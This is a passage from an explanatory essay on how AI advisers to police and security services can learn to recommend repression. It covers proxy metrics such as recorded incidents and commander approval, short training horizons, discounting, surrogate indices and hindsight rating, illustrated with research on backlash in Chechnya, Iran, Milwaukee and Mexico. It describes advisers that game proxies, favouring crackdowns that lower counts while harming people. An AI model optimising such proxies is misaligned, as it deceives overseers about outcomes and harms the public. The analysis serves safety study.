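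Zhukov also measures the outcome only one month later, so a district could go quiet for that month and rise up ten years later without changing the curve. Zhukov points out that violence returned to Chechnya in the 1990s after two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to suppress it, including mass deportation. The theory allows for this because severe repression works only while the government keeps up the threat, as in Ukraine after the famine. A government that uses severe repression is therefore committing itself to a long period of police rule. Zhukov finds that countries have more secret police agencies after a civil conflict, and that the number starts to fall only about forty years later.

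### Censorship

Because anger depends on people hearing about repression, censorship may prevent a backlash. In *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent* (*American Journal of Political Science*), Pop-Eleches and Way (2021) tested whether this helps explain why repression backfires in some places and not others. They used a survey of the same Moldovans before and after the government repressed election protests in 2009, and compared areas with and without independent television.

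Where people could watch independent television, repression led more of them to reject the government's account of events and support opposition candidates. They also became slightly more willing to join an election protest. Elsewhere, repression was associated with more votes for the ruling party and less willingness to protest. Areas with independent television may have differed in other ways, such as wealth or language, so television may not explain the whole contrast. Surveys from 134 countries between 2004 and 2016 show a similar pattern, with the effect of repression on support for the government depending on how easily people could get information from sources other than the government.

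Zhukov's results also lean in this direction, but the two models differ greatly on how much free discussion matters. In the model with a sudden break, repression always increased rebellion in 45% of countries with free discussion and in 20% of the rest. In the other model, the figures are 5% and 3%.

An adviser with no data on the media could miss both effects. Suppose repression leads to ten more protests in the half of a country that has independent television and ten fewer in the other half. The national total doesn't change, so the adviser concludes that repression has no effect. If an adviser does have the data and its options include shutting down the internet, it may learn the more dangerous lesson that repression scores better with a shutdown than without one, and recommend the two together.

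Pop-Eleches and Way list China in 1989, Belarus in 2006, Iran in 2009 and Russia in 2011 as cases where control of information made repression more likely to succeed. Belarus had far larger protests in 2020, and Iran has had four more uprisings since 2009.

### Iran after January 2026

In January 2026, tens of thousands of Iranians protested against an economic collapse. Security forces killed thousands of them in two days, according to Ilves (2026) in the broadcaster Alhurra's Arabic-language newsletter *Six Months Later*. The Jerusalem Post reported soon afterwards that the security forces had "snuffed out" the protests, although rights activists expected more demonstrations eventually if the heavy repression continued.

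The renewed dissent in February made the crackdown look less successful, but war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. According to Amnesty International (2026), the authorities arbitrarily arrested more than 6,000 people between the start of the war and late May.

In October the crackdown looked successful again. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on interviews with more than 75 people, described the fiercest repression in decades. Many Iranians told Reuters that it was working because people who might have protested were too afraid. By then, though, the fear had many sources, including the January killings, the nine months of arrests and executions that followed, and the war.

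In late November Iranian lorry drivers went on strike because freight rates had stayed flat while their costs rose. By the fifth day the strike had spread to 18 cities, according to the drivers' union, cited in Iran International's *Iranian truckers’ strike spreads to more cities on fifth day, union says* (2026). The National's *'Twenty cities, one voice'* (2026) linked the strike to an economy under pressure from sanctions and a blockade. The strike is evidence that ten months of repression had not ended large-scale collective action in Iran, but not that repression caused the strike. An analyst could also reasonably decline to count a dispute over freight rates as dissent against the government.

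Economic protests may still matter for later uprisings. In the MERIP essay on Iran, the sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar describes research finding that districts that had seen more protests by groups such as workers, teachers and pensioners were more likely to join the later uprisings of 2018, 2019 and 2022. Kadivar also cites a social media study that found the number of women appearing without a headscarf rose by 24% immediately after the 2022 protests. The government later stopped enforcing the headscarf law in many places. Judging the 2022 crackdown only by the number of street protests would make it look like a success, because that measure leaves out the decline in compliance with the headscarf law.

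Syria shows that the verdict on repression can change after a much longer wait. New Lines Magazine's *What the Islamic Republic Learned About Repression From Syria* recounts how Iran helped keep Bashar al-Assad's government in power for more than a decade. Rebels ousted Assad in December 2024. An analyst judging the outcome in 2020 could have concluded that massacres had saved the government. Its later fall makes that conclusion look premature, though it doesn't prove that the massacres caused the defeat.

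### Why a longer horizon may not bring restraint

If repression always backfired eventually, looking further ahead would be enough to make an adviser more cautious. The evidence from Chechnya removes that guarantee. Suppose the commander facing Saturday's march has an adviser that ranks options by the number of protests they lead to, and that it makes these (invented) forecasts, all of them accurate:

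| Option | Protests in first month | Protests in each later month | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 8 | 2 | 54 |
| Mass arrests | 3 | 4 | 95 |
| Severe crackdown with censorship | 6 | 1 | 29 |

The adviser recommends mass arrests when its horizon is one month, but with a horizon of two years, it correctly predicts that mass arrests will backfire and recommends the severe crackdown instead. The longer horizon corrects the mistake about mass arrests but produces worse advice. An even longer horizon might reverse the ranking again, but only if it reached the year when the threat of punishment weakened. That could be decades away, and a system that discounts later rewards would give it almost no weight.

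The adviser's forecasts are accurate, but its recommendation is terrible because its objective is to minimise protests, without counting the people killed in the crackdown.

Real forecasts would also be much less reliable than the ones in the table. An adviser that fitted Zhukov's curve to a country with no history of extreme repression would still forecast the effects of extreme repression, and the forecast could be badly wrong. A government that acted on it and fell short of the threshold would have killed more people and created more rebels.

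The threshold hypothesis is also easy to misuse because officials can reconcile it with almost any failure. Zhukov writes that, if the theory is right, backlash happens because governments "sometimes do not repress enough". An official who believes this can treat every rise in dissent as a reason to escalate, and no result short of the government's collapse would show that the official was wrong. Zhukov adds that such research is not meant to advise dictators, who "do not need such advice", but a system trained to minimise attacks could still use the same pattern.

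### Rights and the argument from backfire

One response is to rule out some options before forecasting their effects. On this view, people have rights against torture, arbitrary detention and killing, and a government may not violate those rights even if doing so would reduce dissent. Philosophers call such limits *side constraints*.

A side constraint excludes options that violate rights, while a penalty only worsens their scores. Suppose the commander's adviser adds 20 to the total of any such option, where lower totals are better. The severe crackdown now scores 49, which still beats negotiation at 54. A penalty of 30 would put negotiation first, but with a different forecast the crackdown could win again. Under a side constraint, no forecast, whether persuasive or mistaken, can put the crackdown first, so the commander doesn't need to know when the backlash would come.

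Absolute prohibitions cannot settle every decision about a protest. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids torture without exception but lets governments restrict assemblies when necessary for public safety or certain other reasons. Whether banning a march is necessary depends partly on what would happen without the ban. Forecasts and evidence about whether a ban would backfire therefore matter for milder forms of repression.

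A more practical objection is that the governments most likely to violate rights are the least likely to build these limits into their software. Evidence of backfire can persuade officials who ignore appeals to rights. An interior minister who cares nothing for detainees may still want to avoid a larger protest movement next year. Lyall calls the claim that indiscriminate violence is ineffective the best rhetorical strategy available to human rights activists, but warns that it will be false in at least some conflicts. Activists who rely on that claim alone will have no answer if an official cites the shelled villages in Chechnya as a counterexample.

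The moral and practical arguments for restraint can support each other where a government already accepts some legal limits. In Zhukov's model with a sudden break, repression increased rebellion and never reduced it in 40% of the states that had ratified the 1966 covenant before their conflict began, compared with 2% of those that had not. The other model shows almost no gap, at 4% and 3%, and states that sign such treaties differ from others in many ways. If the larger gap is real, legal limits tend to keep governments in the range where more repression brings more dissent, which gives their officials a practical reason for restraint as well as a moral one. The backfire argument is likely to be weakest where people have the least protection, because a government that accepts no such limits and controls the news has less reason to fear a quick backlash.

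## What the system is told to count as success

In the example of Saturday's march, the adviser recommended a severe crackdown because its only goal was fewer protests, although the commander presumably wanted a safe city. Lasting public safety is the *target outcome*, what the decision-maker ultimately wants. It can take years to become apparent, and no single number captures it, so developers train and judge systems on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target outcome. Repression can improve each of the proxies below while leaving people less safe.

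| Proxy | What it leaves out | How repression could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Incidents that nobody reports | Frightened or angry residents stop calling the police |
| Arrests | Whether the people in custody were dangerous, and what their friends do next | Every extra arrest raises the figure |
| Protest size | Strikes, secret organising, and opponents too frightened to march | A ban empties the square |
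| Forecast accuracy | What would have happened under another response | A curfew makes next week easy to predict |
| A commander's approval | Everything that happens after the commander reads the advice | Firm advice pleases a commander who already favours arrests |

West Midlands Police's knife crime model learns from recorded offences. The former Border Patrol officials judged their flags by the contraband found in searches.

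Officials can also distort a proxy once their careers depend on it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes local officials in authoritarian states who underreport incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance. A system trained on those reports will partly learn what the officials wanted their superiors to believe.

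Approval matters most for language models. In the usual training method, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when a rater can judge success at once, as with computer code that runs, but not when the results of advice arrive weeks later. They write about people who ask chatbots for help with relationships and hard decisions, but a commander choosing between two plans for Saturday is in a similar position. The commander rates both plans before either is carried out, so a plan can score well for sounding decisive even if it leads to a backlash in the autumn.

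### Fewer reports, more crime

Suppose a city has 100 violent incidents a month and residents report half of them. The police then carry out a series of harsh raids. Incidents rise to 110, but residents trust the police less and report only 40% of them.

| | Before the raids | After the raids |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 110 |
| Share reported | 50% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 44 |

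Violence has risen by 10%, but reporting has dropped by a fifth, so recorded violence has fallen by 12%. An adviser rewarded for reducing recorded incidents would learn that the raids worked. With this drop in reporting, true incidents could rise by as much as 25% before the recorded figure rose.

A study from Milwaukee suggests that a drop of this size is possible. In October 2004 a group of mostly off-duty police officers severely beat Frank Jude, an unarmed black man. A local newspaper broke the story the following February. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) compared the number of calls to 911, the American emergency line, with the number expected from the earlier trend. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls reporting crime over the next year. Residents made about 110,000 such calls, so the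 shortfall was roughly 17% of the expected total, close to the one-fifth in the invented example.

Over half the missing calls came from black neighbourhoods. Calls about car accidents, which should depend little on trust in the police, did not fall. Milwaukee also had 87 homicides from March to August 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. Homicides are a useful check because the police usually learn of them whether or not anyone calls. But this comparison with other years has no control group, and many other things could have made one summer more violent.

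*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob, 2020) challenged the finding. The original result depended heavily on one unusual week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story broke. Without that week, the same analysis found no statistically significant effect on calls, and a plot of the raw data showed no drop around the time of the story.

Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, accepted that the week was a problem and removed it. They replied that the story broke in February, when crime is at its lowest, and that calls stayed fairly flat while recorded crime rose with the temperature. When they controlled for weekly temperature, their analysis again showed calls falling below the expected level, but recovering within a few months rather than after more than a year. The result depends on how the model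 handles the seasons, so the Milwaukee evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

*Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2024) later compared 911 calls with gunshots detected by fixed microphones in 13 American cities. This measure of crime does not depend on anyone calling the police. In the weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, detected gunshots more than doubled while calls fell by nearly 25%, so calls per gunshot fell by more than half.

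City Journal, an American magazine, objected that such call records usually include contacts that police officers start themselves. It also pointed out that calls about gunfire did not fall below their earlier level, relative to gunshots, until July. Ang and colleagues report that their result holds when they leave out the calls most likely to have come from police, and acknowledge that calls about gunfire rose for about four weeks before falling. The pandemic and the nationwide protests make it hard to say how much of the change was due to the murder, but the records do show how much trends in calls can differ from trends in violence. Across the cities, the total number of calls was almost unrelated to residents' opinion of the police, while calls per gunshot were lower where more people viewed the police unfavourably.

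The invented example is therefore realistic in size, though the best evidence for it concerns police brutality and ordinary crime rather than the repression of protest. A city can use microphones to check its count of shootings, but it has no similar device for counting people who have joined an underground movement.

### The surrogate paradox

The raids looked successful because the police could not see every incident. A proxy can also mislead when the police measure it perfectly. In the *surrogate paradox*, an action improves a proxy that normally goes along with a better target outcome, but makes that outcome worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives a commercial example, in which a change increases users' short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

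Suppose that, in ordinary times, each protest this month is followed by two more over the next year. Mass arrests prevent five protests this month, which suggests that there will be ten fewer next year. But the arrests also anger the detainees' families, who organise 16 protests that would not otherwise have happened. The change in next year's protests is

2 × (−5) + 16 = +6

The police counted this month's protests correctly, and early protests were indeed linked to later ones. The proxy failed because the arrests also angered the families, and that anger affected later protests but did not show in this month's count.

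A hidden common cause can produce the same paradox. If prosperity reduces protest both this year and next, quiet months will usually come before quiet years. A city that clears its streets by force gets a quiet month without the prosperity, so a quiet year may not follow.

Mexico's campaign against drug cartels shows how misleading a count of captures can be. In March 2009 the government published a list of its 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 its forces had captured or killed 20 of them. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) examined how homicides changed after the government removed 18 cartel leaders and 119 lieutenants between December 2006 and 2010. Cartels are criminal businesses rather than political opponents, so a rise in killings is not backfire as defined here, but counting captures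 has the same problem as a measure of success.

The government may have captured leaders in places where a gang war was already starting, which would make the captures look more harmful than they were. Calderón and colleagues therefore compared each municipality with a weighted mix of others that had a similar history of homicides but no captures. They used homicides of men aged 15 to 39 as a proxy for cartel killings. In the six months after forces removed a leader, these homicides were 36.5% higher than in the comparison group, and homicides in the rest of the population were 34% higher. Nearby municipalities had about 30% more homicides in the rest of the population between six and twelve months after the capture. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect on homicides in the same municipality.

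The results for leaders come from only a few places, and no comparison group can rule out every hidden difference. If these results are right, an adviser that counted captures would have recommended more of them, while one that counted homicides could have detected the harm within six months. In this case, a better proxy would have helped more than a longer wait.

Arrests of less senior figures may also need to be judged over a longer period. Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that removing cartel leaders could briefly reduce violence, which then rose in the longer term as groups broke up and new ones entered the market. The brief fall followed only the arrest, not the killing, of mid-level leaders. An adviser that counted homicides for only a few weeks could miss the later rise and rate mid-level arrests as safe.

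Cartels do not always break up when they lose a leader, and those that stay united can still be violent. On 22 February 2026 Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Within hours the cartel was burning vehicles and blocking roads across 20 states. García-Ponce (2026) wrote in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox* that a violent split was the outcome most consistent with past research, but that the cartel's loose network of regional groups might hold together. By October the cartel had not split internally, according to an American report described by Alcántara Contreras (2026) in *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?*.

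The early benefit and later harm of police stops may show up in different data. *Do Stop, Question, and Frisk Practices Deter Crime?* (Weisburd and colleagues, 2016) examined street stops in New York by day and week in very small areas, and found that they modestly reduced crime. *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops on adolescent black and Latino boys* (Del Toro and colleagues, 2019) followed boys in the ninth and tenth grades, roughly 14 to 16 years old. Boys the police had stopped reported more delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier delinquency. Psychological distress explained part of the link between stops and later delinquency.

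Both findings could be true. The stops might deter crime on a street this week and also make some of the boys more likely to break the law next year. Nobody assigned the stops at random, so the boys may have differed in ways the surveys missed, and self-reported delinquency can't simply be subtracted from recorded street crime to give a net effect. Still, a place-based forecast that learns from weekly crime on each street could register the deterrence but miss the boys' later offences, which might happen elsewhere or go unreported to the police.

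### How an accuracy score hides backlash

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of a threshold for individual risk scores the autocrat's *calibration dilemma*. A lower threshold catches more of the government's opponents but also harms more innocent people, which provokes backlash.

The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If that means it is right about 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. A system that flagged nobody would be more accurate, at 99.999%, but it would miss all ten threats.

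Now suppose the police detain everyone the system flags, and one in 500 innocent detainees becomes an active opponent as a result. The table compares some thresholds, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Opponents caught | Innocent people detained | Accuracy | New opponents | Opponents still free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.999% | 0 | 10 |
| High | 6 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 2 | 6 |
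| Medium | 10 | 10,000 | 99% | 20 | 20 |
| Low | 10 | 50,000 | 95% | 100 | 100 |

The high threshold leaves the fewest opponents free, even though flagging nobody gives the best accuracy and the medium and low thresholds catch the most opponents. If only one innocent detainee in 5,000 turned against the government, the medium threshold would do best, leaving about two opponents free. The right threshold therefore depends on how people react to wrongful detention, which the accuracy score does not measure. Even the last column leaves out the harm to innocent people, and in an authoritarian state the "threats" may be peaceful critics.

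The backlash may even improve the accuracy score. If the developers label people by what they do in the year after the system scores them, someone who joins the opposition because of a wrongful detention will count as a correct prediction. This feedback loop can corrupt the data that a system later learns from.

The arithmetic is sound, but Anastasopoulos and Lian have less direct evidence that false alarms cause backlash. Their main case is China's Health Code, a phone system that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. Some people received a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Public anger at the controls led to protests in several cities in November 2022, and the government lifted most restrictions the next month. But the protesters also objected to the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular even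 if every code had been correct. Separately, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. A better threshold would not have prevented this, because the abuse was deliberate.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI can't remove the dilemma. A more accurate model would still have to trade one kind of error against the other, but it could reduce both. If the system in their example wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would flag about ten people rather than 10,000. They give separate reasons to doubt that governments will reach that accuracy: people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the data. Fear can keep people quiet after wrongful detentions, so many false alarms won't necessarily cause a quick backlash.

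### Predicting the late outcome from early measures

One fix is to replace the single proxy with a combination of early measures that together predict the target outcome. The economist Susan Athey and co-authors developed a method for this, the *surrogate index*. It needs one set of data on older cases in which the late outcome is already known, and another on recent cases in which some places received the new treatment and only early results are available.

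An analyst first uses the older cases to learn how early measures predict the late outcome. Write S for the early measures, such as protests and tips to the police in the first month, X for facts known beforehand, such as the size of the city, and Y for protests over the next two years. The index, μ(S, X), is the average value of Y in older cases with those values of S and X. The analyst then works out the index for each recent case and compares the averages:

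estimated effect = average μ after arrests − average μ after talks

Suppose that after mass arrests a city typically has three protests in the first month and 20% fewer tips, while after talks it has eight protests and no fall in tips. In the older records, cities with the first pattern went on to have 60 protests over two years, and cities with the second had 50. An adviser looking only at first-month protests would prefer arrests. If it instead used an index that predicts two-year protests from both early measures, it would prefer talks, because the fall in tips was an early warning of more protests later.

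Companies also use simpler versions. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes practice in industry, calls one of them an "autosurrogate". It uses the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. A police force does something similar if it assumes that a 10% fall in protests this month means a 10% fall over the year. That would be a serious mistake whenever repression reduces protest at first and increases it later.

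The method can work well where companies run many controlled experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions based on an index of the first 14 days agreed about 95% of the time with conclusions based on effects measured on day 63, but the index detected only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial by day 63.

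*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target in order to raise revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. Repression puts all of them under strain:

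- **Unconfoundedness.** Once the analyst allows for the known facts X, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how each place would have turned out anyway. Netflix can assign users at random, but police usually repress where they expect trouble. The near-random shelling in Chechnya is a rare exception.
- **Surrogacy.** Once the analyst knows S and X, learning which treatment a place received must add nothing to the prediction of Y. Fear breaks this assumption. Two towns may both have no protests, one because its residents are content and the other because they are terrified. The early measures look the same, but the second town may rise up when the threat eases, as the evidence from Ukraine suggests.
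- **Comparability.** The link between early measures and the late outcome must be the same in the older and recent cases. That link could change if a government gains control of the internet or loses the power to punish its opponents.

More early measures can make surrogacy more plausible. A drop in tips, or private interviews like those in Zimbabwe, might reveal anger that a count of protests would miss. But people who fear the state may lie to interviewers, so a government that punishes critics will find it especially hard to get honest answers. The index also needs older cases with results recorded over the full delay. To predict backlash ten years from now, an analyst needs records that are at least ten years old, and politics and technology may have been quite different then.

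*The Proximal Surrogate Index* proposes a version of the method for cases with hidden confounding. It may help where an analyst has good indirect measures of the hidden causes, but no statistical adjustment can account for anger that left no trace in the data. A surrogate index is therefore most useful to a security adviser when reactions appear within months and leave early signs, such as a loss of cooperation with the police.

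### Judging advice after its consequences

The other repair changes when people rate the advice. The developers could wait until a plan's consequences are known, instead of asking the commander to rate it on Friday, or they could simulate the consequences and show them to the commander first. Liang and colleagues tested the second approach in *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They trained language models as consultants in three simulated settings and showed evaluators simulated outcomes before they rated the advice. These models were significantly more useful to people than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied.

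Waiting for real consequences avoids the need for a simulator but has other problems. If the commander chooses mass arrests, nobody sees what talks would have led to. A commander who sees unrest six months later may blame the arrests or decide there were too few. The adviser also needs many completed cases before it can learn much, and each one may take months or years.

Simulation is quicker and can show the results of several options, but the simulated consequences have to be roughly right. In the earlier example, arrests prevented eight protests in the first month but caused three more in each of the next six. If a simulator assumed only one extra protest a month, it would show a total of two fewer protests instead of ten more, and the plan would look like a success. Arrests reduce the total only if they cause fewer than about 1.3 extra protests a month. Research on repression rarely gives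 an estimate that precise, and the true figure probably varies between cities.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for complex processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold. Repression is that kind of process, since protesters and police respond to each other while bystanders decide whether to join in. If developers use a language model as the simulator, its assumptions about backlash will come largely from its training, and an adviser trained on its simulations will pick up those assumptions, right or wrong.

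Hindsight also leaves the choice of goal to the rater. A commander who cares only about the number of protests could still prefer a severe crackdown to negotiation. Developers could include deaths, detentions and residents' views in the simulated results, and ask people other than the commander to rate them. The adviser would then learn from more of the consequences, but only those within the simulated period.

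## How far ahead the system is trained to look

A system's *horizon* is how far into the future its training or evaluation counts consequences. Developers have to set one because they can't wait indefinitely for results, and they may choose a convenient one, such as next week's crime records or the length of a simulation. *Horizon mismatch* occurs when important consequences arrive after the horizon ends. It can lead an adviser to recommend a crackdown that backfires, even if the adviser measures public safety perfectly.

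### A crackdown counted over forty weeks

Suppose a city's police answer a wave of unrest with a crackdown. It prevents 10 incidents a week in weeks 1 to 4, changes nothing in weeks 5 to 8, adds 3 incidents a week in weeks 9 to 40, and has no effect after that. In total, it prevents 40 incidents and causes 96, a net increase of 56.

The simplest kind of horizon is a *cut-off window*. The system counts every incident up to a certain week equally and ignores everything afterwards.

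| Window | Incidents prevented | Incidents added | Net effect of the crackdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 0 | 10 fewer |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 0 | 40 fewer |
| 8 weeks | 40 | 0 | 40 fewer |
| 13 weeks | 40 | 15 | 25 fewer |
| 21 weeks | 40 | 39 | 1 fewer |
| 22 weeks | 40 | 42 | 2 more |
| 40 weeks | 40 | 96 | 56 more |

The result favours the crackdown over any window of up to 21 weeks and counts against it over 22 weeks or more. An analyst who checked the four-week result again at eight weeks would find the same number and might conclude that the effect had settled. If incidents followed this pattern, a count over about 90 days, the period Lyall used in Chechnya, would still show the crackdown as a clear success.

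A tool trained on next-week outcomes is scored only on what happens within a week. Incidents in week 9 cannot change the score the forecast received in week 1, so the 96 later incidents do not weaken the case for the crackdown.

Such a tool might still predict the backlash once it is under way. If its inputs include a record of past police operations, it could learn that cities tend to have three extra incidents a week some months after a crackdown. In week 20, it would correctly forecast extra incidents in week 21. But the police needed to know about the backlash in week 0, when they were choosing what to do. A one-week forecast made then would have shown only the ten incidents that the crackdown was about to prevent. To use what the tool has learned, somebody would have to chain forty of its forecasts together for each option and add up the predicted incidents.

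### Discounting

Reinforcement learning systems often use a gradual horizon instead of a sharp one. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the standard definition of the total that such a system tries to maximise:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

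Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. Each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by half if γ is 0.5, and by 1% if γ is 0.99. If the task never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the total finite, which makes it much easier to prove that a learning method will settle on an answer. Developers therefore have mathematical reasons to discount later rewards, and these are unrelated to how much next autumn's violence matters.

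Researchers usually summarize a discount factor, γ, by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ at 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and all later steps carry the other 37%.

In the forty-week example, the reward is the number of incidents prevented, so an added incident is a negative reward. Weekly discounting gives these totals:

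| Weekly factor | Effective horizon | Prevented, discounted | Added, discounted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 weeks | 34.4 | 12.5 | 21.9 fewer |
| 0.932 | About 15 weeks | 36.1 | 22.5 | 13.6 fewer |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 37.1 | 32.1 | 5.0 fewer |
| 0.97 | 33 weeks | 38.2 | 48.8 | 10.6 more |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | 39.4 | 76.1 | 36.7 more |
| 1 (no discounting) | No limit | 40 | 96 | 56 more |

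The preferred choice switches near γ = 0.958, an effective horizon of about 24 weeks. Discounting has little effect on the early benefit, which is between 34 and 40 in every row, but it cuts the later harm from 96 to as little as 12.5.

The effective horizon that a discount factor gives depends on the length of each step. With weekly steps, a factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of almost two years, and the system rejects the crackdown. With daily steps, the same factor is equivalent to about 0.932 a week, and the system recommends the crackdown. With hourly steps, the effective horizon is about four days. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling an experimental type of engine, avoids this problem by fixing the horizon in physical time and calculating the discount factor from the step length. For an effective horizon of 40 weeks,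 a security adviser would need a factor of 0.975 with weekly steps or about 0.9964 with daily ones.

A cut-off window gives every week inside it the same weight, so it avoids the systematic tilt towards early rewards that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls "discounting bias". This suits a task with a known end, such as a game with a fixed number of moves. But nobody knows in advance how long resentment will last, so a window long enough for one crackdown could be too short for the next.

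Raising γ doesn't always move a system steadily towards restraint. In the forty-week example, the system's choice switches only once because the crackdown's effects change from good to bad only once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a case where the choice switches twice. One path gives 10 points immediately. The other gives nothing at first, then 50 points, then minus 50. A system takes the immediate 10 points when γ is 0.2, the other path when γ is 0.5, and the 10 points again when γ is 0.9. Repression that brings quiet, then revolt, then exhaustion could produce the same kind of reversal, so testing an adviser at two discount factors would not establish how it behaves between or beyond them.

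Discounting can also make a system put off a solution forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves that, for some costs and discount factors, the best discounted plan loops forever and never reaches its goal, even though the undiscounted cost of looping is infinite. Suppose that a settlement with protesters would immediately cause 15 incidents, from hardliners on both sides, and end the dispute, while holding the protesters down would mean one incident a week forever. At a weekly discount factor of 0.932, the endless series counts as only 1/(1 − 0.932), or about 14.7 incidents. The system therefore chooses to hold the protesters down, and will make the same choice every week. The paper adds that a careful choice of discount factor can prevent this. In this example, a factor above about 0.933 would make the system choose the settlement.

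Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over the long run, which gives early and late results equal weight. This works for a policy that the police apply repeatedly. A rule of cracking down once a year would add 56 incidents a year, and the average would reflect them. But the average is useless for a one-off decision, because 56 extra incidents don't change an average taken over an endless future.

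Even with a weekly discount factor of 0.99, an incident ten years away has about half a percent of the weight of one next week. No practical discount factor therefore covers delays as long as those in Ukraine.

### Counting late harm and detecting it

Setting γ close to 1 would make the system count late harm, but the system would also have to detect that harm in its data, which is a separate problem. An adviser with a one-week window ignores the backlash however clear the records are. Extending the window to two years would give the backlash its full weight, but the adviser may still never find it in the records.

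*Statistical power* is the chance that an analysis detects an effect that is really there. For a given power, the number of observations needed is proportional to

(σ / δ)²

where σ is the usual random variation from week to week and δ is the size of the effect. The crackdown's early effect is 10 incidents a week and its later one is 3, so detecting the later one takes (10/3)², or about 11 times as many observations. If weekly incidents typically vary by 10 either way, a conventional test with an 80% chance of success needs about 16 weeks of data after crackdowns, and as many comparison weeks, to find the early effect. To find the later one it needs about 175 of each.

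The later effect lasts eight times as long, so each crackdown provides eight times as many weeks of data on it. If every week were an independent observation, four crackdowns would provide the 16 weeks needed for the early effect and about six would provide the 175 weeks needed for the later one, so the two effects would be almost equally easy to find. But weeks in the same city are not independent, because a factory closure or a bad harvest can raise unrest for a whole year, and averaging over that year doesn't remove the increase. In the extreme case, where random variation lasts as long as the effect does, each crackdown provides only one independent observation. Finding the later effect would then take 175 comparable crackdowns, eleven times the 16 needed for the early effect, and few countries could supply that many.

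That calculation also assumes that nothing else happens in the meantime. Forty weeks is long enough for an election, a rise in food prices or, as in Iran in 2026, a war. It is also long enough for the police to carry out several more crackdowns, which makes it hard to tell which action caused a later result. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the *credit assignment* problem.

Crackdowns whose effects overlap can make the problem much worse. If the police in the example repeat the crackdown every eight weeks, there will eventually always be four earlier crackdowns each adding 3 incidents a week, for a total of 12. Each new crackdown removes 10 a week for four weeks, so the city alternates between 2 and 12 incidents a week above its original level. Yet incidents fall by 10 a week as soon as each crackdown starts and rise by 10 when it lapses. An adviser that learned from these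 records with a short window would find overwhelming evidence that crackdowns work and that the city needs another one.

Stopping the crackdowns would look like a mistake for a long time. Incidents would stay at 12 above the original level for eight weeks, then fall to 9, 6, 3 and 0 at eight-week intervals as the effects of past crackdowns ran out. Until the 37th week, the running total of incidents would be higher than if the crackdowns had continued. A police force that tried restraint for six months and then reviewed the figures would probably conclude that restraint had failed.

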